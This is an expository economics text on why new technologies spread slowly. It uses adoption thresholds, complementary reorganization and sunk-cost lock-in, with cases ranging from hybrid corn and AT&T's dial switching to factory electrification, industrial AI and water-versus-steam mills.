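Farmers disagreed about where the threshold was. *The Combine Harvester in Missouri* asked owners of combines, which both cut and thresh grain, how many acres of grain would justify buying one with a ten-foot cut. The 39 answers averaged 116 acres, but some owners said 70 and others 200. The cost records suggested that 70 to 80 acres was enough. If other farmers were as cautious as the owners, those with 90 acres would have decided against a combine that would have paid.

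So size is a better guide to which farms will tend to buy first than to whether a particular farm will buy.

### Hybrid corn and hybrid maize

Farm size matters much less for seed, because farmers can buy it in small amounts, but hybrid corn still reached some places years after others. In his 1957 study, Zvi Griliches separated when hybrid seed became available in an area from how fast farmers there adopted it.

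Seed companies determined when hybrid corn became available in each area. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, where the soil, climate and pests were different, so companies had to develop separate varieties. They went first to the areas where they expected to make the most money, such as those with a lot of corn and large farms, where each visit by a salesman could sell more seed. Farmers in areas the companies reached later could not have adopted hybrids sooner, even if they had wanted to.

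Griliches argued that once suitable seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended mainly on how much farmers gained from it. Rural sociologists objected that he had neglected farmers' existing practices and their access to persuasive information. Griliches replied that these things affected how profitable the seed was, or seemed to be, so it was a mistake to treat them as competing explanations. David thought this reply conceded more than Griliches intended, because if a farm's circumstances affect profit, the same seed can be profitable for one farmer and not for his neighbor.

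Hybrid corn needed more nutrients to deliver its higher yield. According to David, a farmer who switched might have to buy fertilizer tanks, dig a well and find a new way to control weeds. He also needed enough cash to buy seed again if the harvest failed. These costs were partly fixed, so a farm with little corn or poor access to credit could sensibly refuse a seed that was profitable on nearby farms. Griliches had used a single measure of profit for each area, so he could not see these differences between farms.

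Averaging over areas can also make adoption look slower than it was in any one area. Suppose hybrid seed takes six years to go from 10% to 90% in each of two equally large regions, but reaches the second region ten years after the first. In the combined figures, the same rise takes nearly 14 years. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that farmers were slow or the gains were small, when the main cause of the delay was that half of the farmers had to wait for seed.

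Gross cites the economist Tavneet Suri among the researchers who explain slow diffusion by differences in costs and benefits. Hybrid maize greatly raised average yields in Kenya, but many farmers did not plant it, which led many people to think those farmers were making a mistake. For a 2011 study, Suri followed the same households over several seasons and used their switches to and from hybrid seed to estimate how the gain differed from farm to farm.

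The farmers whose yields would have risen the most were not planting hybrid seed. Getting seed and fertilizer was unusually expensive for them because they lived where roads and access to suppliers were poor. Another group gained less but could get seed and fertilizer cheaply, and planted hybrids every year. A third group gained almost nothing and planted hybrids in some years but not others.

Suppose hybrid seed would add $100 to the value of a farmer's harvest, but the seed, the fertilizer and the journeys to fetch them would cost $120. That farmer is right to refuse it. Another farmer, who lives near the supplier, would gain $50 and spend only $20. The average gain in yield is $75, but only the second farmer would profit. Telling the first farmer about the higher yield would not change the decision, but a shop in the village might, because it would reduce the cost of travel.

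Differences in the land can also affect whether a machine pays. In a 1971 study of Britain, David found that many fields needed drainage and a new layout before a reaper could work on them. At the costs of the time, the investment would not have repaid a loan at 3.5% interest before 1875.

### Farm and factory robots

Larger farms still adopt machinery sooner than smaller ones. The US Department of Agriculture found that 70% of large-scale crop farms used automatic steering in 2023, compared with 52% of midsize ones. The gap is consistent with a threshold size above which the equipment pays, though larger farms also tend to have easier credit and more specialized staff.

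The rule applies differently to milking robots. One robot can milk about 60 cows, so a herd of 20 leaves an expensive machine idle for most of the day. Beyond 60 cows the cost per cow falls much less, because a larger farm needs more robots, about ten for 600 cows. Very large dairies also have a cheaper alternative to robots than small ones do, because a few workers in a big milking parlor can milk hundreds of cows an hour. Mid-sized farms may therefore have the most to gain from robots.

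The economist Anders Humlum applied the threshold logic to industrial robots in Danish manufacturing. In his model, a firm pays a one-off cost to adopt robots and can then produce more cheaply. Firms with more output have more to gain, so they tend to adopt first, and others follow as the cost falls. The Danish records also show that firms expanded their output after adopting, while cutting production workers and hiring technical staff. As with the reaper, users are larger than non-users partly because they adopted the machine.

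### A threshold for computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to computer vision, software that interprets images. Earlier studies had mostly focused on which tasks AI could do, but they also examined whether an employer would save money by using it.

*The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by some of the study's researchers, explains the method. The researchers went through a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation and picked out 414 that computer vision could take over. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be. They then used earlier research on how accuracy improves with data and computing power to estimate the cost of building such a system by customizing a general vision model. Finally, they compared this cost with the wages an employer would save.

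Their example is a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Automating the checks would save at most $14,400 a year (5 × $48,000 × 0.06), far less than the system would cost. That is $2,880 per baker, so if a system cost, say, $144,000 a year, a bakery would need 50 bakers to break even.

"Beyond AI Exposure" found that 36% of jobs in US businesses outside farming included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, so much of the 23% must have been in far larger organizations. A firm with more than a million workers would still have left 15% of its vision work to people.

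These figures are dated because they use 2022 wages and the cost of customizing a separate system for each task. A general model that can work from written instructions needs less customization, which lowers the fixed cost and makes automation profitable at a smaller scale. The estimates also include only the wages saved when a system fully replaces a person at the same accuracy, so they leave out some benefits that could have justified a purchase even in 2022. A system that helped bakers check ingredients faster, or caught spoiled flour they missed, might pay for itself in a smaller bakery.

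Sharing a system changes the result as much as it did for reapers. If suppliers sold each system across a whole industry at a competitive price, 88% of wages would be worth replacing, up from 23%. In the example, ten small bakeries could cover the $144,000 together.

Sharing a system reduces only the costs that bakeries can split. They can divide the cost of training a model to recognize bad flour, but each needs its own camera and someone to install it and deal with its mistakes. If these local costs came to $15,000 a year, a bakery that saves $14,400 a year would refuse the system even if the software were free. Suppliers would also need data from many firms to build a shared system, and Stackpole notes in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* that this would require companies to cooperate. The 88% estimate also assumes competition, while the Brookings article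 predicts that the advantages of scale will leave some industries with one dominant supplier, which could charge more.

Lower system costs expand automation more gradually. The savings from automating a task range from under $1,000 to more than $100 million, so each halving of the cost makes only a limited further set of tasks worth automating. The study therefore predicts an initial burst of automation followed by a slower phase, in which AI eliminates fewer jobs each year than the economy already loses through normal turnover. This prediction holds for a wide range of assumptions about how fast costs fall. But a rapid move to shared services could make it wrong, because nearly four times as much of the work would then be worth automating, even if systems cost as much to build.

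## Changes a firm must make before automation pays

A threshold calculation takes the saving from a machine as given. In many firms, though, the saving depends on what else the firm changes, such as its layout, staffing, software or other equipment. Spending on these changes is called complementary investment, and without it an otherwise profitable machine may lose money.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to buy a machine and whether to reorganize its work. Its yearly profit would be:

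| | Old organization | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 95 |
| Machine | 90 | 130 |

The machine lowers profit by 10 in the old organization and raises it by 35 in the new one. Economists call two changes complements when each is worth more if the firm also makes the other. Here making both changes raises profit by 30, although either change alone lowers it.

A careful manager can easily miss this, because testing each change separately doesn't measure the effect of making both. The obvious way to test a machine is to install it, keep everything else the same and compare the results. That trial would show a loss of 10, and a separate trial of the new organization would show a loss of 5. Both results would be accurate, but the manager might wrongly add them together and expect to lose 15 by making both changes.

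The more changes a firm could make, the harder it is to find a profitable combination. Two yes-or-no changes give four combinations to compare, and ten give 1,024. And if one manager buys the equipment and another organizes the work, neither can raise profit by acting alone.

### Telephone operators at AT&T

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why this took nearly a century. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. On a logistic curve, that pace implies that going from 10% to 90% coverage would take about 38 years, although the Depression slowed installation during the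 1930s.

The switch did only one task, connecting two telephone lines. Operators had done this by plugging wires into a switchboard, but they also did other work. In a large exchange, one operator answered the caller and usually passed the call to a second, who rang the other telephone. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls or helped callers who had trouble getting through. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) adds that operators took messages, made wake-up calls, gave out the weather and sports scores, and sent for the police or a doctor.

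AT&T could give most of these duties to other workers. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the harder problem was that the company had designed the rest of its business around operators.

Before AT&T could automate calls in cities with several exchanges, it had to make telephone numbers dialable. Callers in these cities asked an operator for the exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial with ten digits could not transmit a name. AT&T put letters beside the digits so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Customers also needed new telephones and directories, and AT&T used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach them to dial. Some resented doing work that operators used to do for them.

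AT&T also had to rewire its exchanges, sometimes put up new buildings, and develop equipment that let manual and automatic exchanges pass calls to each other. It needed new ways to monitor calls and handle emergencies. It hired maintenance workers, and in the months before a changeover it needed temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear. Much of its cost shifted from wages to equipment, and regulators had to approve any resulting change in prices.

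Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can block automation. Each activity, such as billing, involves one task of its own and one task that all activities share, which here is switching. Automating either task saves α/2. The activity also costs β less if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the cost of one activity is:

| Switching | The activity's own task | Cost |
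|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Automatic | Manual | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Automatic | Automatic | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |

Whenever β is greater than α/2, automating only the switching raises the firm's cost, so the firm should not do it even if the switch is free. The model shows how a mismatch could have held AT&T back, but Feigenbaum and Gross could not measure β.

To study what happened when a city changed to dial service, they reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of these "cutovers" and combined the dates with census records of telephone workers from 1910 to 1940. For cities of up to 100,000 people, they compared changes in employment after a cutover with changes in cities that still had manual service.

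The number of operators fell by about 36%. (Feigenbaum and Gross call this nearly 50%, but their estimate of −0.443 is a change in the logarithm of the number.) The operators' average age rose by a year and a half, probably because the remaining calls were harder and needed more experience. Telephone companies also employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and fewer electricians.

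AT&T did reorganize its local workforce, but these figures can't show that the need to reorganize caused the delay, because almost any complicated machine needs mechanics. The company's records are better evidence, and they suggest the simpler explanation that early automatic equipment wasn't good enough. AT&T tried it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company tested automatic systems almost continuously from 1907, but they took about another ten years to match operators for speed and accuracy.

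AT&T therefore spent much of the thirty years before 1919 waiting for a better switch, just as farmers waited for better tractors. Feigenbaum and Gross don't separate this wait from the time AT&T spent adapting its business. Doing so would be hard, because the engineers were improving the switch partly to make it work with the existing network.

### Why small exchanges came last

In 1917, AT&T began advising its local companies to install automatic switching in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The company took another sixty years to finish automating, mainly because it had much less to gain in small towns.

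Q telephone subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. A hundred subscribers have 4,950, and a thousand have 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Operators in large cities had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and route calls through more connecting lines. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual service rises with the square of the number of subscribers. On this assumption, automation saves about a hundred times as much in an exchange ten times the size.

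That is probably too steep. In the industry figures that they report, the number of employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.7 in 1922, when operators still connected most calls. Better switchboards may have offset some of the growing complexity. The saving only needs to grow faster than the cost of the equipment for large exchanges to come first, however, and the record for 1940 is clear:

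| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it lost its operators.

Small exchanges could use automatic switches much earlier, though. Price points out that independent telephone companies, mostly in small towns and rural areas, adopted them first. The first system opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, and about 300,000 subscribers had automatic service by 1910. A machine could provide night service in places that could not afford a night operator. Early automatic equipment also cost more per customer as a network grew, which favored small networks. As new companies, the independents also had less to rearrange. AT&T's local companies, meanwhile,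 promoted their operators' personal service to attract customers.

### What AT&T's delay can and cannot explain

A small manufacturer that delays buying a machine may lack money, expertise or a reliable supplier. AT&T had plenty of capital, had studied automatic switching for years, and owned an equipment maker, Western Electric, that could design switches to suit it. Its delay in adopting the technology must therefore have had other causes.

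The way regulators controlled AT&T's prices should have encouraged the monopoly to automate. Price regulation could have slowed automation, because a company that has to pass its savings on to customers has little reason to cut costs. But the regulators let AT&T earn a return on its capital, so it could justify higher prices by replacing wages with equipment. Newspapers often reported that prices rose when dial service arrived.

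The effect of weak competition is harder to judge. Feigenbaum and Gross note that automation also took a long time abroad. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But a state postal service ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competing companies would have done. The American independents are the closest comparison, and some automated more than twenty years before AT&T.

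Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that more competition would have slowed automation by dividing customers among smaller networks. They cite research finding that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. The AT&T case is good evidence that money and expertise are not enough for rapid automation, but weaker evidence about how long a firm with strong rivals would take to automate.

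### Electric motors in factories

Manufacturers had many rivals, and they also took decades to replace steam with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if most of the machines were idle, and the machines had to stand in rows beside them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes three ways of using electric motors instead:

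| Method | How it worked | Main changes to the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Line shaft drive (from the 1880s) | A large motor turned the existing shafts | A motor replaced the engine |
| Group drive (from the 1890s) | Each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines | Machines moved into separate shops or groups |
| Unit drive (common after the First World War) | Each machine had its own motor | New layout, redesigned machines and often a new building |

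Cheaper power was a minor benefit. Group drive typically used 20–25% less coal than steam, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

Unit drive offered much more, because managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and spend less on moving materials. Removing the shafts and belts also made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% with the same machinery and workers. These figures may exaggerate the typical gain, since manufacturers with good results had more reason to report them.

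Unit drive also depended on changes outside the factory. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, and toolmakers had to redesign their products to work with individual motors. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Power companies had to expand as well. Factories generated 64% of the electricity for their motors in 1909, but by 1919 they bought most of it. Few owners wanted to scrap steam equipment that still worked, so unit drive was easier to adopt in new plants.

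Devine's figures suggest that productivity rose well after electricity began to spread:

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

In a 1990 paper, Paul David used the history of electrification to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Manufacturing output per hour rose by 12% from 1909 to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten years. By David's estimates and more recent ones, electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s (Damron 2025, *Gains from factory electrification*).

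The timing alone is weak evidence, because much else changed in the 1920s. Damron used records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 to compare mills before and after they electrified. Electricity raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity (output relative to labor, equipment and power together) by 9%. The mills had also installed more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the gain. Damron concludes that the mills must have arranged their machines better.

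Mills that used only electricity were also much more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, as one would expect if motors raised productivity more in mills that also reorganized. But the comparison does not follow the same mills over time, so the fully electric ones may have been more productive for other reasons, such as being newer.

A 10% gain is too small to directly explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. Electric motors' share of capacity rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If electrifying a factory raises its output per hour by 10%, this would add about 2.5% to the national figure for output per hour, which rose by 72%. The calculation leaves out factories that already had electricity and switched from group to unit drive, which may have gained a lot. Cotton mills may also have gained less than other factories. Still, the estimates that electricity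 caused up to half of productivity growth rely on aggregate statistics, and Damron's mills provide little support for an effect that large.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, question whether there was a long delay. They compared industries in US counties from 1890 to 1940 by how much energy each industry had needed before electrification and how close each county was to an early hydroelectric plant. They found that electricity raised labor productivity quickly, that the gains lasted, and that organizational changes also came quickly.

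If they are right, factories spent much of the delay waiting for electricity to arrive. Damron found some support for this in North Carolina, where factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away. Factories may still have had to reorganize to get the full benefit, but they may have done so much faster than the usual account implies.

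### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization can also make a new technology look less productive at first than it is, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the purchase as investment. They usually don't count the hours employees spend redesigning their work or learning new methods, although these also cost money now and raise output later. Economists call this intangible investment.

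For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their normal work and redesign the production process. Suppose that each year of their work creates an asset worth 10 units, and that the finished process then contributes 4 units of output a year. After the change, all 100 workers return to production and the firm produces 106 units:

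| | Before | During the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Uncounted intangible investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Contribution of uncounted intangible capital | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| Productivity with intangibles included | 100 | 100 | 102 |

During the change, measured productivity is too low because statisticians miss part of what the workers produce. Afterwards it is too high because they credit the ordinary workers and machines with output that comes from the earlier redesign. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly tracing a J over time.

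The same errors occur in national statistics. Measured growth tends to be too low while intangible investment grows faster than the stock of intangible capital, and too high when investment slows but the stock is still growing.

A dip does not prove that gains will follow, because the first two years look the same whether the ten workers' redesign succeeds or fails. Breakdowns and confusion during a change may also cause a real loss of output, which would appear even if statisticians counted everything correctly.

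### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in manufacturing. With the US Census Bureau, they added questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories for 2021 and linked the answers to data on output, workers and equipment. About 23% of plants used some AI, but most of those used it lightly. The survey came before the spread of generative AI and covered uses such as inspecting products and planning maintenance. They also compared data on about 55,000 firms in 2017 with data from 2012, when they assume hardly any used AI.

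They combined the answers into an index of AI use. The table shows how productivity changed with an increase of one standard deviation in AI use:

| Comparison | Change in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with similar characteristics in 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI expertise, 2021 | about −44% |

All three estimates are negative, the third far more so than the others. It is based on managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding them back. Plants that did not report this problem used more AI, and the estimate depends on the assumption that the answers were related to productivity only through AI use. It applies only to plants that would not have used AI heavily without the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

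The assumption is questionable. Only about 12% of managers named expertise as a barrier, and a manager who had never considered AI had no reason to name it. Those who named it may have run unusually ambitious and productive plants, in which case the method would overstate the harm from AI. The two smaller estimates are a better guide to the average plant.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This weakens the explanation that less productive plants were more likely to adopt AI.

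The 2025 paper also contains evidence that the losses came from real disruption as well as uncounted investment. Plants that used more AI had more unfinished goods in stock, bought more robots and cut their workforces. Among them, plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. These older plants also dropped some established management practices, such as reviewing production figures with frontline workers, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of their productivity loss to this. These results all depend on the same questionable assumption about expertise, so their direction is more believable than their size.

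Later results were better. Among firms that survived to 2021, those that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over the four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Leaving out firms that closed probably makes AI look better, because failed AI projects may have contributed to some closures. The data also can't show whether or when the average user made up its early losses.

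### Uses that fit existing work and uses that need a new system

Many uses of a new technology need little reorganization. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who in 2022 distinguished point solutions from system solutions. A point solution improves one task and leaves the others as they were. For example, a bank that gets better software for spotting fraudulent payments can handle suspicious payments much as before.

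A system solution is worth little until the firm redesigns other work around it. For example, an online store might predict what its customers want and ship it before they order. Even if its predictions were accurate, the store would also need a cheap way to collect and resell whatever customers sent back.

How much else must change before automation pays depends partly on how many other tasks rely on the one the machine takes over. A washing machine replaced hand washing without requiring many other changes. Barcode scanners replaced some of the work at supermarket checkouts, but stores could not get the full benefit until manufacturers printed codes on packages and stores had software to track stock. When the US tax agency began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

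The same technology can be a point solution or part of a system solution. A factory could use an electric motor to turn its old shafts, or put one on every machine. The first was much easier to install, but it could save only part of a small power bill.

AI that works within an existing process has a similar limit. If the staff of an insurance office spend 20% of their time writing letters and AI halves that time, the office saves 10% of its staff time. Even if AI wrote every letter instantly, the office could save no more than 20% unless it also changed how it checks claims, approves payments or deals with customers. A trial that changes only the letter writing cannot measure what the office would gain from a complete redesign, or how long the redesign would take if AI could do some of it.

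## Old equipment, established firms and new entrants

Even a new machine that requires no reorganization can be a bad purchase for a firm that already owns a working one. Suppose an old machine costs $8 per unit of output to run, in wages, fuel and repairs, and its purchase price adds $4 per unit in interest and depreciation. A new machine does the same work for $10 per unit, including its purchase price.

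An entrant, a new firm choosing its equipment, compares the new machine's full cost of $10 a unit with the old machine's $12 and buys the new one. An incumbent, a firm that already uses the old machine, compares $10 with $8, because the other $4 is a sunk cost, money already spent that it cannot recover by selling the machine. Switching would raise the incumbent's costs by $2 a unit, so it keeps the old machine.

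The economist W. E. G. Salter set out the general rule in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). An incumbent should scrap working equipment only when the total cost of the new method falls below the running cost of the old one. Entrants should choose the new method earlier, as soon as its total cost is below the old method's total cost. If the new method's cost falls by 3% a year, it takes about 13 years to drop from $12, the old method's total cost, to $8, the old method's running cost. During that time, it makes sense for established firms to keep their old machines even as new firms buy the new one.

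The wait is shorter if the old machine has a resale value, because an owner who keeps it gives up the sale price. If that price were worth $3 per unit, keeping the machine would cost $11 per unit, and the owner should switch. The wait also shortens as the old machine's repair bills grow, and as wages rise if it needs more labor than the new one.

Competition may not force the incumbent to switch either. Entrants can push the price down to $10, but they lose money below that. At $10, the incumbent earns $2 a unit above its running cost. That is less than the $4 it needs to recover its original investment, but more than it would earn by closing. Entrants can drive out only firms whose old equipment costs more than $10 a unit to run.

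### Water and steam in American mills

*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies how US flour and lumber mills switched from water to steam power. A steam engine turned a mill's machinery much as a water wheel did, and the materials and products stayed the same. Millers therefore had less to reorganize than factory owners who later installed electric motors, so the effect of old equipment is easier to isolate.

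The researchers digitized all known surviving records of individual businesses from the manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. This gave them about 80,000 observations, each of one mill in one census year, across 689 counties. They then matched mills from one census to the next by owner, industry and location.

Entrants were about four times as likely to use steam as incumbents that had used water at the previous census. The share of entrants using steam rose from 29% in 1860 to 47% in 1880, while the share of those incumbents that had switched to steam rose from 8% to about 12%. Of the steam mills operating in 1880, 84% had opened since 1870, and only 5% were older water mills that had switched during the decade.

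This gap does not prove that old equipment held incumbents back, because mills that had chosen water might have had other reasons to prefer it. Hornbeck and colleagues therefore compared counties with different amounts of potential waterpower, calculated from each river's flow and drop. In counties with one standard deviation less waterpower, entrants were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to use steam, while water-powered incumbents were only 3 to 5 points more likely to switch to it.

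Salter's rule predicts this difference. Where rivers are poor, millers have to spend more on dams and ponds, but that expense matters only to those who haven't built them yet. Another possible reason is that millers who chose water in such counties had probably found the few good sites, and so had less need of steam.

Fires provide a small natural test because they destroy an established firm's old equipment, so it has to choose new equipment as an entrant would. E. E. Locke & Co. of Mifflin, Pennsylvania, used water in 1850, lost its mill to a fire in 1857, rebuilt it and was using steam by 1860. In Bethlehem, the Luckenbach brothers already needed more power than their creek could supply, and they installed steam engines in 1877 after their mill burned down. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that some millers who stayed with water had no lasting preference for it.

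### How much it cost to switch

Hornbeck and colleagues then built a model of millers' decisions to open, close and choose a power source, and estimated the costs that best explained those decisions. In the model, water equipment cost about $433 in an average county, and steam equipment cost about $583 in 1850. An entrant that chose steam therefore paid $150 more than one that chose water. An incumbent with a working water wheel had to pay the full $583 to switch to steam, plus about $34 in other switching costs.

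The incumbent's extra expense of $467 is its switching cost, equal to about two months' revenue for the median mill. Of this, $433 (about 93%) is money the miller had already spent on water equipment.

That percentage assumes that old water equipment had no resale value, which the study did not estimate. The assumption is plausible, since nobody could easily move a dam or a millpond to another mill. But if millers could have recovered half of the equipment's price, the sunk part of the switching cost would be about half as large. Other obstacles, such as refitting the mill or difficulty in borrowing, would then have to explain much more of the incumbents' reluctance to switch. The study is therefore better evidence that switching was costly than that these other obstacles were small.

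### Recurring lock-in

More than half of mills still used water in 1880, although almost all the millers who had built water wheels before steam was widely available were gone. Mills closed so often that only 2% of those active in 1880 had existed in 1850. A mill counted as new if its ownership had changed completely, so more than 2% of the buildings may have survived.

Hornbeck and colleagues explain this by what they call recurring lock-in: small new mills kept choosing water, and those that survived then had water equipment of their own to protect. For example, suppose that equipment and processing cost:

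| | Equipment, per year | Processing, per barrel of flour |
|---|---|---|
| Water | $40 | $1.00 |
| Steam | $100 | $0.80 |

Steam saves 20 cents a barrel compared with water power. A new mill would pay $60 a year more for steam equipment than for a water wheel, so it should choose steam if it expects to make more than 300 barrels a year. A mill that already has a water wheel would have to pay the full $100 a year for steam equipment, so it should switch only if it makes more than 500 barrels a year.

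A miller who opens with 200 barrels a year should choose water. If the business grows to 400 barrels, someone building a new mill of that size should choose steam, but this miller should keep the wheel. Cheaper steam can have the same effect even if the mill doesn't grow. If the yearly cost of steam equipment falls to $70, a new miller should choose steam above 150 barrels, while one who already has a water mill should wait until it makes 350.

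In the estimated model, steam lowered the cost of producing each unit by about 9% compared with water, but its fixed operating costs were $757 a year, compared with $269 for water. Even small steam mills needed an engineer and a fireman, and kept the engine running all day. A mill had to spend more than $5,000 a year on labor and materials before the saving covered the extra $488, and the median mill in 1850 had sales of only about $2,500. So water still suited many small mills late in the century, even though a steam engine had by then become cheaper to buy than a wheel and dam.

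Millers could become locked in without being shortsighted. Only about a fifth of mills survived from one census to the next, so many owners would have closed or sold before they had any reason to switch to steam. For them, paying more for steam at the start would have been a poor investment.

The census records offer some support for this explanation. Water mills opened within the previous decade responded to local waterpower about as weakly as water-powered incumbents in general. In the model, about a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if starting afresh in 1850 stayed on water because of their old equipment. That share falls over time but settles at about a sixth, because some small mills always choose water and then grow.

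### How long lock-in delayed steam

The model estimates that steam would have reached 30% of mills in 1854 if water mills could have switched without any loss, and 23 years later, in 1877, if they could never have switched.

*Gaining Steam* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the research, describes a gap of more than two decades as the delay compared with what actually happened. This overstates the delay, because the 23 years separate two hypothetical cases. Actual adoption was roughly halfway between them, so the delay from switching costs was probably closer to a decade.

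The researchers also tested whether switching costs always slow a new technology this much. They simulated technologies that half of mills would eventually use, and measured how long each took to reach 47%. In every case, an incumbent that switched had to abandon equipment it could not sell:

| New technology compared with the old one | Time to reach 47% of mills |
|---|---|
| Higher fixed cost, lower cost per unit (like steam) | 16 years |
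| Identical costs | 3 years |
| Lower fixed cost, higher cost per unit | Within the first year |

A new technology with a low fixed cost spreads quickly because small entrants choose it immediately and never have to switch from the old one. Its low fixed cost also lets in small firms that could not have afforded the old equipment. Switching costs cause a long delay only when the old technology keeps attracting new firms.

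### How much depends on the model

The gap between entrants and incumbents, the rapid turnover of mills and the different responses to waterpower come directly from the census records. The size of the switching cost and the length of the delay come from the model. The model's 15 parameters were estimated to match 15 features of the data, so its close fit to those features is not evidence that it is right.

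Patterns that the researchers did not use to fit the model provide a better test of it. The model predicts fairly well how much more common steam was among entrants in counties with little waterpower. But it predicts that incumbents in those counties would be 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to switch to steam, about twice the actual figure. Real incumbents therefore responded less to scarce waterpower than the model's did, either because switching was harder than the model assumes or because incumbents differed from entrants in ways it leaves out.

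Estimates of the economic harm from lock-in are even less certain. By Salter's rule, keeping an old machine that costs $8 to run instead of spending $10 on a new one saves resources for society as well as for the owner. Lock-in is wasteful only if switching also benefits others. Hornbeck and colleagues think switching to steam did, because local knowledge of steam grew as more mills used it. They infer this benefit mainly because revenue in counties with little waterpower grew about twice as much as the model predicts without it.

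They then estimated the effect of spending 1% of the mills' yearly output in 1850 on buying old water equipment from mills that switched to steam. The net gain would have been about 11% of a year's output. The gain would have been only 1.6% if the number of new mills had stayed the same, and without the benefit to other steam users the scheme would have lost 0.7%. Anyone arguing for paying firms to scrap old equipment therefore needs good evidence of these wider benefits.

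### When new firms speed diffusion

New firms can spread a technology even if no incumbent ever switches, but the pace depends on how many firms are new each year and how many of those choose the technology. Suppose the number of firms stays constant, every firm is equally likely to close, and a new one replaces each that does. The share using the new technology would be:

| Firms replaced each year | Entrants choosing the new technology | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
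|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | 80% | 96% |
| 15% | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| 5% | All | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 30% | 12% | 19% |

About 15% of the mills turned over each year, and roughly 30% of entrants chose steam in the 1850s. Even with such rapid turnover, steam's share of mills could not have passed 30% unless more entrants chose it or incumbents switched. Where firms last longer, diffusion can be slow even if every entrant chooses the new technology.

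Turnover also depends on how much the old equipment costs to run. If it is cheap to run, incumbents can survive at prices too low for anyone to enter, and new firms enter mainly when demand grows or old firms close for other reasons. Growth can also lead incumbents to adopt the new technology. In the opening example, a firm that needs a second machine should buy the new kind for $10 a unit, even while it keeps the first. Mills could seldom expand this way, and only about 1% used both water and steam.

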